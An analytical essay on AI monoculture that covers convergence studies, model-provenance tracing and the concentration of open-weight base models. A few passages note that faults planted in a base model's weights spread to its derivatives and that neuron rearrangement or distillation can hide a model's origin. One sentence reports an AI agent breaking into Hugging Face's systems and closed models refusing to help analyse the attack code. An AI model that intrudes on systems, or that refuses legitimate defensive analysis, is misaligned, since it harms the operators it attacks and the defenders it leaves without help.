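Hedden and Raghavan's second objection to monoculture concerns agency, and it has two opposite versions. The first is that a person who fails at one firm can't prepare better and try again at the next if a central system scores everyone once and for all. The second is that people might have too much power over their results, because they have only one algorithm to game. Hedden and Raghavan had heard both versions in conversation but had not seen them in print.

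They answer the complaint about too little agency by saying that a sensible algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as education. They also doubt that every kind of agency is worth protecting. In Peng and Garg's model, sending more applications makes an applicant more likely to succeed only under polyculture, where each application is another chance. US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school, so a system that rewards extra applications tends to favour applicants from private schools.

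The complaint about gaming is harder to answer. Using an earlier model, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that gaming works best against a single evaluation, since a trick raises one score a lot while real improvement raises every score a little. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people could also pick one firm among many and game its algorithm. They could, but the trick would then help them only at that firm. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest averaging many algorithms into one, which would make tricks less rewarding. They conclude that agency is not a compelling reason to prefer either system. This is reasonable for hiring, but it has little bearing on deliberate attacks on shared software.

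### Information and experiment

Hedden and Raghavan give most weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information. Part of this objection is Peng and Garg's finding that many independent judgements together pick better people than one does. The other part concerns learning over time. For example, people might choose in turn between two products, each taking whichever has the better record so far. If the better product has an unlucky start, people stop buying it and nobody discovers the mistake. If separate groups keep their own records, at least one group is likely to stay with the better product. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely to misidentify the better option.

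They do not think this settles the matter. Their strongest response is that a single algorithm can combine the judgements of many. In simulated markets of 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse than both. In a second simulation, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from the results. Separate algorithms again did better than an ordinary shared one, and pooling everyone's initial information produced the highest total quality of hires. They add that online platforms already experiment with options that look less promising, and that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks.

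The argument is weakest on whether anyone would build the combined algorithm, which Hedden and Raghavan admit might be impractical. Pooling the opinions of every hiring manager, for example, would require asking them all, which defeats much of the purpose of having an algorithm. Without pooling, their results favour separate systems over a shared one of similar accuracy. This advantage shrinks as the separate systems' errors become more alike, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that real alternatives are less independent than they are in the models. Human recruiters, for example, share biases too, such as a preference for attractive candidates.

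### What still holds after separate fine-tuning

Two firms that fine-tune the same base on their own data fall between monoculture and polyculture, where the paradox in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model mostly disappears. In the three-candidate example, fine-tuning might give the firms the same ranking some of the time and independent, equally accurate rankings the rest of the time. At the accuracies used above, the loss then disappears once the rankings are independent in about one case in ten. A smaller advantage in accuracy could bring a loss back, but the largest possible loss shrinks as the rankings become more independent.

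The information argument partly survives. Peng and Garg do not model derivatives, but their reasoning extends to them. Write the score that firm f gives an applicant as

v + B + X_f,

where v is the applicant's true value, B is an error that comes from the shared base and X_f is an error of the firm's own. With many firms, the highest score removes the effect of the separate errors, as it did for Alice and Bob. It does nothing about B, which is the same in every score. The market ends up choosing as if all the firms used one algorithm whose only error was B. Fine-tuning therefore improves on a true monoculture, but adding more derivatives of the same base cannot remove the mistakes that they all inherit.

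The strength of the exclusion argument depends on the same division. If three systems each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a person, all three will do so one time in a thousand. If the mistake comes entirely from the base and fine-tuning doesn't change it, all three will do so one time in ten. Hedden and Raghavan's answer that someone else gets the job still works only where places are limited. Creel and Hellman's objection applies wherever enough organisations inherit the same mistake, even if their products differ in most other ways.

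Whether fine-tuning corrects such a mistake depends on the new data. If a base model handles a dialect badly because its training data contained too little of it, a company whose own data include many speakers of that dialect may correct the fault. Companies whose data also lack those speakers probably won't, however much their training methods differ. Bommasani and colleagues' own experiments with shared base models gave mixed results that varied with the method of adaptation.

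## The argument that models converge whatever base they come from

The third argument is that models from different developers already behave so similarly that a mistake in one base will probably turn up in another too. The first two arguments rest on the assumption that some companies can avoid a mistake in a shared base by building on a different one.

### Artificial Hivemind

The main evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests, meaning those that allow more than one valid answer. GPT-4o picked them out from 37,426 requests that people had sent to GPT-4, taken from a public collection of chat logs called WildChat. About 58% of the open-ended requests ask for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming, among other overlapping categories.

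The researchers then chose 100 of these prompts and put them to more than 70 open and closed models, 25 of which the main paper covers in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at settings that left plenty of room for chance. To compare two answers, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the lists are a and b, the similarity is

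cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Individual models repeated themselves a great deal. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, and in 79% of model-prompt combinations the average similarity between pairs of answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max scored 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching".

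In one of the paper's most striking examples, two models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Both were Alibaba's Qwen models, so the match is not evidence that models from different developers converge.

### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt

Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually have a similar length and tone, even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar this makes them, using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models in *Artificial Hivemind* are therefore about as close as two answers with different ideas.

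Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs did. That share is two to three times as high, a much smaller difference than a comparison with random pairs suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* cautions that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale.

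Another of the original results suggests that models still differ somewhat in how they answer. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each prompt and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average, which they read as convergence. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 answers would come from about 22 models if nobody could tell the models apart, and from one if the models had nothing in common. The observed average of eight is closer to the figure for models with nothing in common.

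It is also unclear whether people's answers would vary more. A river appeared in 90% of the 43 models' metaphors for time, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), did compare models with people on standard creativity tests, and found that models' answers resemble one another substantially more than people's do.

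In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, up to eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. When he asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and when the models could choose any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". Even answers that differed from the most common one were alike, since 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

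The one-word limit does not seem to cause this convergence. When Parikh removed the limit, 95% of the replies still led with "oak". His panel also includes models released as late as autumn 2026, so the convergence is not limited to older models. I think these results are better evidence than the embedding scores, although naming the same tree is very different from making the same mistake about a patient.

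### Correlated forecasts

Forecasts can be wrong, so they offer a more direct test of shared mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. For each question, the error is

e = p − o,

where p is the probability that the model gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

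Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. If k forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the noise as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent forecasters would. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3), so adding a second and third model would reduce the noise only slightly.

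The result may not hold for newer models, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them several times. The answers may also have been in the models' training data, because many of the questions had resolved before training ended. Spiro marked 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were both extremely confident and right. Removing these questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaks of that kind don't explain the result. But the filter misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had learned.

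A more serious problem is the way the study defines an error. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that half the events happen and that two machines each print a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each machine's forecasts is 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is

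0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

Two forecasters guessing independently at random would therefore have errors about as correlated as those of Claude and Gemini. The models' forecasts weren't random, but on the questions left after the leak filter they were not much better than guessing. Their average squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.25, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Spiro compares the models' correlations with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. He did not calculate the human correlation for his own questions, where the shared outcome would raise it as well. The study is much weaker evidence of convergence than it appears from its headline number.

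*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts directly. The researchers, from the forecasting company Mantic Technologies, tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. xAI's Grok 4 differed more, as did a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b given extra training on forecasting questions.

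They then searched for the best team of five forecasts, which contained two from the fine-tuned gpt-oss and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points and excluding the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could easily replace them. So three models from separate developers were nearly interchangeable, while a derivative of an open model added something they lacked. The differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Some of the similarity among the strongest models may also be due to their accuracy, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

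### Why separately built models might converge

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why models converge. The usual suggestions are that developers train on much the same web pages, use similar post-training, and train on the outputs of one another's models.

Overlapping web data would give different models the same facts, gaps and prejudices. Spiro found some support for this. Before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" most on roughly the same topics as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87. He infers that the models picked up biases already in human writing. But the calculation uses only five topics, and for questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28.

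Shared text can't fully explain the convergence if its only effect is to make models repeat common words. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetables in Parikh's census. If models had picked answers in proportion to how often the words appear in text, the most popular answer in a category would have had an average share of 12%. Its actual average share was 63%, so something else must be amplifying a mild preference.

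Post-training may be one cause of this convergence. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared human and model reviews of the same 742 books. People's average opinions of the books ranged from very negative to very positive, whereas reviews by the chat version of Llama 2 were positive for nearly all of them. The researchers suspect that training models to please people causes this narrowing. Some narrowing can be useful, since they also found that models write correct and efficient code more often than the human programmers in their sample.

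Parikh followed three openly documented post-training processes stage by stage. The models moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. Even so, post-training may mostly bring out a tendency that was already there. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, based on experiments on pretrained models.

*Artificial Hivemind* also suggests how preference training could narrow a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and compared the average ratings with the scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during preference training. The scores agreed much less with the ratings when people considered the answers about equally good. A model trained on those scores may learn an arbitrary preference among equally good answers. If developers use similar reward models,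 their models may well learn the same preference.

### Kimi-K2 and Claude

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could make two models alike even if they share no weights. A developer may also do this by accident, because the web now contains so much text from chatbots.

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of distillation in how models use software tools. They gave 18 models from eight developers 150 customer-service tasks involving airlines, shops and telephone companies, and compared each model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode.

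Any competent model has to use certain tools, such as the cancellation tool when cancelling a flight. Yang and colleagues therefore treated a tool as mandatory for a task if every successful model used it, and as optional if only some did. Their first measure is how often two models make the same choice about optional tools, such as whether to look up a booking before cancelling it. The second compares the order in which models habitually act, such as whether they check a change afterwards or retry after an error. The third compares how they feed the result of one tool into the next. The action score is the average of the three. Separately, another AI model rated how similar the models' wording was, from 1 to 5.

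| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Optional tools | Order | Reuse of results | Action score | Wording (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking off) | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
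| Kimi-K2 | 70.2% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 77.9% | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

The thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was the closest to Claude of the models from other developers. It was closer than Anthropic's Opus 4.1 on optional tools and reuse of results, though not overall. Kimi and Claude also both tended to begin with words such as "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", which GPT-5 did not.

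Yang and colleagues tested whether their measure can detect distillation by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 records of Claude doing such tasks. The Qwen model's action score against Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its score against DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

This experiment shows that distillation makes models similar, but the similarity between Kimi and Claude could have other causes. Moonshot and Anthropic might have trained on similar tool-use exercises or rewarded the same cautious habits. Kimi could also have picked up Claude's manner from conversations that users posted online. In the table, Kimi agreed with Claude on optional tools more often than Claude did with itself when its thinking mode was off, so a high score on that measure isn't a reliable sign of ancestry.

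The baseline for how similar models from the same developer are also rests on little data. Yang and colleagues report that models from the same developer score 5.9 points higher than models from different developers, but they compared only two same-developer pairs and one different-developer pair. The similarity between Kimi and Claude is a good reason to investigate Moonshot's training data, but proof would require evidence about the data themselves.

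### Similar code, different solutions

Even if models give similar answers, the people who use them may not produce similar work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to build the best model for a given problem.

He starts with the random seed, a number programmers set so that others can reproduce their results. Any number works, but many choose 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026.

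Burtch then measured how much the submissions to each contest differed in the text of their code, by comparing words and symbols, and in their approach to the problem, by using an embedding model designed for code. The average distance between texts was stable at about 0.78 before ChatGPT. It then fell by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 by mid-2026. The code converged mainly in routine matters such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts. Contestants' use of machine-learning algorithms did not become more alike, and the distance between approaches did not change significantly.

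Approaches may still have become less diverse. The margin of error on their trend includes a decline of up to 0.0021 a month, faster than the one he found for the text. Approaches were also slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code, as estimated from the comments. A ten-percentage-point increase in that share went with a fall of 0.009 in the distance between approaches and 0.017 in the distance between texts.

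Burtch suggests that people decide what they care about and leave the rest to the model. A Kaggle contestant may choose the algorithm but not the random seed. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed. A user who knows what he wants can get varied work from very similar models, which studies of raw outputs alone would miss. This is less reassuring where people simply accept the answer, as a patient might with a medical chatbot.

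### What convergence would mean for open release

If the third position is right, both supporters and critics of open weights overstate how much the choice of base matters. The error in a firm's score, which the previous section divided into a shared part B and the firm's own part X_f, would have three parts:

C + D_b + X_f,

where C is common to all models, D_b is particular to base b, and X_f is the firm's own. Adding derivatives averages out X_f, and adding bases averages out D_b, but neither does anything about C. The third position amounts to the claim that C is large. None of the studies above measures it for mistakes that matter, and the forecasting correlations can't supply the figure because of the way they treat outcomes.

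Models built on different bases could converge in behaviour and still have different technical faults. Two models can give the same answers with entirely different weights, so a flaw that someone plants in one model's weights need not exist in the other's.

Open weights could still be useful to people who want something different. In Parikh's census, the persona- and community-tuned models, such as Hermes 4 70B, were the most unusual group. Judged by what the other models said, their answers were on average about half as likely as those of the leading American models. But much of this difference came from greater random variation in their answers, and most of the unusual models moved back towards the common answers when Parikh made them give their single most likely word. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared how models discuss solutions to climate change and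 found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

The freedom to fine-tune open models can also make them more alike. Yang and colleagues needed only 200 examples to move a Qwen model's behaviour towards Claude's. If thousands of developers fine-tune different open models on the outputs of the same popular chatbot, their products could converge despite having different bases.

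The third position does not easily explain the differences that remain. If similar data and methods push all models together, it is not obvious why Grok 4 forecasts differently from its rivals, or why models from the same developer still tend to share habits. The trend also varies between model families. Parikh found that the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have given more conventional answers with successive releases, while Claude's did so until its fifth generation and then became more varied. Two models of that generation, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, differ clearly from each other. Parikh has no explanation for why Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times.

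## How many base models the derivatives rest on

In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 69% of new derivatives of the leading open language models. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, so derivatives that rely on this one supplier can still have different base models. The best-known counts are by developer or model family, and they differ widely depending on which models they include and how they treat copies.

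### Hugging Face's own count

Hugging Face (2026) published *State of Open Models*, a report on activity on its site, on 14 August. The main passage, quoted by the American technology research firm Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, which is 2.6 times "Meta's total footprint" and 4.7 times the Llama repositories alone. Google follows with 82,506. The third-largest source is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models.

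The phrase "Meta's total footprint" is vague. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, takes it to mean the number of models derived from Meta's, which would be about 58,000, with about 32,000 for Llama. On that reading, Unsloth can be third only if it has more than 58,000 derivatives, or if Hugging Face ranked individual accounts and split Meta's total among several of them.

Alibaba claims that Qwen has over 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares these claims with Hugging Face's figures of 151,448 derivatives and 2.045 billion downloads in 2026. Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope, which could explain some of the gap. Even on Hugging Face's figures, Qwen is well ahead of Google, with 418 million downloads, and Meta, with 227 million (Fortune, 2026).

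The Qwen family grew by about 180 to 210 repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026, so it gained more models in a day than the whole granite-3.1 tree contains (147). Laufer and colleagues, who drew that tree from their records of 1.86 million models, found that families vary widely in size and structure. Qwen's growth seems to have continued at the same rate after July. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's autumn report, reports over 170,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of November, roughly what 180 to 210 a day would produce.

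Another widely repeated figure from the August report is that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) lists 2.96 million public model repositories, so 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories. Most uploads are rarely downloaded (85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads), but the download figures don't measure how many base models the popular ones come from.

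The most downloaded models are also mostly not the ones people build chatbots on. None of the top 25 dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. One of the most downloaded, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models, in which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 9.1% of the downloads and the top ten together have 24.8%.

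Qwen's derivatives make up only about 5% of all repositories on the site. This is compatible with a share of 69% because the 5% is measured against every repository, including image generators, classifiers, speech models and the many models that declare no parent. Measuring how concentrated the derivatives of language models are requires a narrower sample.

### How the lead passed from Llama to Qwen

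The 69% figure comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. The report counts a model as a derivative only if its uploader declares a parent on that list and the model has more than five downloads. It excludes re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers, because these would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

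Three families have led in turn:

| Month | Leading family | Share of that month's new derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% |
| August 2024 | Llama | 44% |
| February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |

Mistral, a French company, owed its lead to two early models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta overtook it after releasing Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024 and began to rise with Qwen 2.5 that September. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen 3 and Meta released Llama 4. Qwen continued to grow while interest in Llama levelled off, and by February 2026 Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen to 11%.

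Qwen later passed Llama in cumulative downloads, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942.1 million to Llama's 476.0 million. The Decoder reports that a Stanford analysis also dates the change to September 2025. In that month, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models.

Qwen seems to have become the most popular base later than June 2024, the date Lambert and Brand give. They attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got through their filter, and say Llama had its largest lead in the second half of 2024. The figure for February 2026 may be unusually high too, since Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. They describe Qwen's share from May 2025 onwards as 40% or more and growing slowly.

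Developers choosing a base model today favour Qwen much more strongly than the total number of existing derivatives suggests. Hugging Face counts 2.6 times as many derivatives of Qwen models as of Meta models, but Lambert and Brand found that Qwen gained about six times as many new ones as Meta in February 2026. The two counts use different rules, so the comparison is rough. Older derivatives of Llama and Mistral remain available, so the full set of derivatives is more varied than the new additions.

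Qwen's lead also depends on model size. It has 44% of downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek has 47% among those with more than 250 billion. Small models account for more of the total downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

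### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If one supplier has the whole market, H is 1. If n suppliers have equal shares, H is 1/n, so 1/H can be read as the number of equal suppliers that would give the same concentration. (Some economists write shares as percentages, in which case the index runs up to 10,000.)

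Lambert and Brand's download counts from May 2026 show how much the result depends on whether one counts developers or models. The table lists the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the most popular size range in their data.

| Model | Developer | Downloads (millions) | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 152.4 | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | 133.8 | 20.6% |
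| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | 64.6 | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 63.0 | 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral | 58.7 | 9.0% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | Meta | 42.3 | 6.5% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta | 42.0 | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Mistral | 31.3 | 4.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-hf | Meta | 31.2 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | 30.2 | 4.6% |

By developer, Alibaba has 44.9%, Meta 41.2% and Mistral 13.9%, so

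H = 0.449² + 0.412² + 0.139² = 0.39.

That is as concentrated as a market with 2.6 equal suppliers. If each model counts separately, the sum of the ten squared shares is 0.14, equivalent to about seven equal models. But the models are not all independent. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the instruction-tuned version of Meta-Llama-3-8B, and treating the two as one model raises the sum to 0.15.

Concentration among new derivatives, measured with the same index, fell and then rose. Mistral's 57% share in December 2023 contributes 0.32 to the index, Llama's 44% share in August 2024 contributes 0.19, and Qwen's 69% share in February 2026 contributes 0.48. Other developers add a little to each figure.

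Counting individual base models instead of families would lower this figure by an amount that depends on how evenly each family's derivatives are spread across its models. If n models divide a family's share s equally, they contribute s²/n instead of s². For example, if Qwen's new derivatives were split equally among 20 models, its contribution would drop from 0.48 to 0.024. If nearly all of them came from a single model, its contribution would hardly drop.

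Whether to count individual base models or whole families depends on the risk. If someone plants a fault in the weights of one Qwen model, the fault affects that model's descendants. If Alibaba's training data lack examples of some disease, every model trained on those data could have the same gap. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, that would affect the supply of new base models across the Qwen family.

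### A wider and less concentrated market

*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers far more than language models. It uses Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counts at most one download per user per day. The researchers dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of the 1.88 million on the site. These account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

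Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell, partly because the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion brought in many hobbyists and small groups. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these developers quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models.

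The concentration index was highest around 2021. The paper gives it as about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the two figures are probably swapped, because grouping developers by country can only raise the index, for the same reason that grouping models by developer raised it in the example above.

For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the leading accounts were:

| Account | Share of downloads |
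|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% |
| comfy | 5.4% |
| Qwen | 4.6% |
| stable-diffusion | 3.6% |

The squared shares of the top ten accounts add up to 0.046, and the remaining accounts can add at most about 0.01. H is therefore about 0.05 when calculated by account, compared with 0.39 for the three developers in the previous example. It is below 0.01 when calculated by individual model, since even the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads.

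These figures make the market look more varied than it is. The lmstudio-community account, which leads the table, mostly repackages other developers' models for people to run on their own computers. Someone who downloads its copy of a Qwen model is still relying on Qwen. The researchers therefore also ran the analysis with downloads of derivatives credited to the base model's developer. Developers outside the top 20 still had more than half of downloads by the end of the period, so repackaging doesn't explain all of the apparent variety.

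The two studies are compatible. The market for all open models became less concentrated up to 2025, while new derivatives of language models increasingly came from Qwen. Lambert and Brand's sample is more relevant to chatbots and assistants, and more recent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* had already suggested that DeepSeek and Qwen might be starting a new period of consolidation.

### What the counts leave out

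Counts of derivatives can include many near-copies. Hugging Face found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54. If Hugging Face's total of 151,448 derivatives includes all these conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand leave conversions out, which makes sense for measuring how many new models people train. Including them would be better for estimating how far a defect could spread, because a converted copy has the same defects as the original and may have many users.

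Re-uploads also obscure the original base. If a developer fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names that copy as the parent, counting direct parents puts the new model under Unsloth instead of Alibaba. Lambert and Brand's method also misses any derivative whose uploader left the parent field empty.

Download counts can overstate how much a model is used, because software often fetches models automatically, for example each time a programmer tests a change. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M in its routine tests, although hardly anyone uses the model. To reduce this problem, some of the paper's analyses count only downloads within a year of a model's release.

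Counting repeated downloads can change the totals enormously. Hugging Face's public counter recorded 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 70% of the 2.2 billion downloads that *Economies of Open Intelligence* found for 851,000 models over five years, after removing repeats by the same user on the same day. Use of the site has grown since then, but surely not by enough to explain the difference.

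The counting method may also affect estimates of national shares. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts the Chinese share of downloads at 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put it at over 45% for recent models in 2025, using the paper's public dashboard, which does not remove repeated downloads in the same way. The periods and samples also differ, so repeated downloads may explain only part of the gap.

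Download counts can also understate use, because they don't record how often a model is run after it is downloaded. A company may download a model once, keep the file on its own servers and use it to answer millions of requests. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, for example, closed models refused to help analyse the attack code, so staff ran a quantized version of the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

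### Tracing a model's origin from its weights

When an uploader doesn't declare a parent, researchers can often find it by comparing weights. Two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. So if a suspected derivative has weights W′ and a possible base has weights W, and the difference

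W′ − W

is small throughout, the two are almost certainly related.

The difference between a derivative's weights and its base model's weights can also show how a developer made the derivative. If the developer used LoRA with rank 16 and then merged the adapter into the model, the difference is sBA, where B and A are the adapter's matrices and s is a scaling factor. Each column of the difference is then a combination of the 16 columns of B. Full fine-tuning rarely produces such a simple pattern. After quantization, the differences are about the size of the rounding error. The *modelDNA* method uses samples of the weights, so investigators do not need to compare complete models.

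Comparing weights doesn't always identify a model's parent. The difference between two models is the same size whichever came first, and two models derived from the same base can be close to each other because both stayed near it. Release dates can help. Someone can hide a model's origin from a simple subtraction of weights by rearranging its neurons, which doesn't change its answers. Distilling a model into a newly trained one leaves no similarity in the weights.

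An investigator also needs the derivative's weights. Companies that offer a product only through a website or app do not publish them, so outsiders usually can't use this method on commercial products.

### Large American models and commercial products

Most open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and July 2026 started from Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's August report. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, describes this finding in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), and The AI Wire gives the same account.

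The finding covers quantization, conversion to other formats and adaptation to particular hardware as well as fine-tuning. The chip company AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model of that size. An AMD conversion of a Chinese model is meant to behave like the Chinese model and run well on AMD's chips. The finding is therefore good evidence that American companies rely on Chinese weights, but it does not show how many new models they have trained from them.

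American developers released some large original models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters. But in five of the seven months, the largest American original had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, so anyone who wanted a very large open base model usually had to choose a Chinese one.

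Developers of well-known models also build on one another's work. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1. It had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way, and the resulting model had 4.6 million downloads. A count by developer would attribute both to DeepSeek, although one is built on Alibaba's weights and the other on Meta's.

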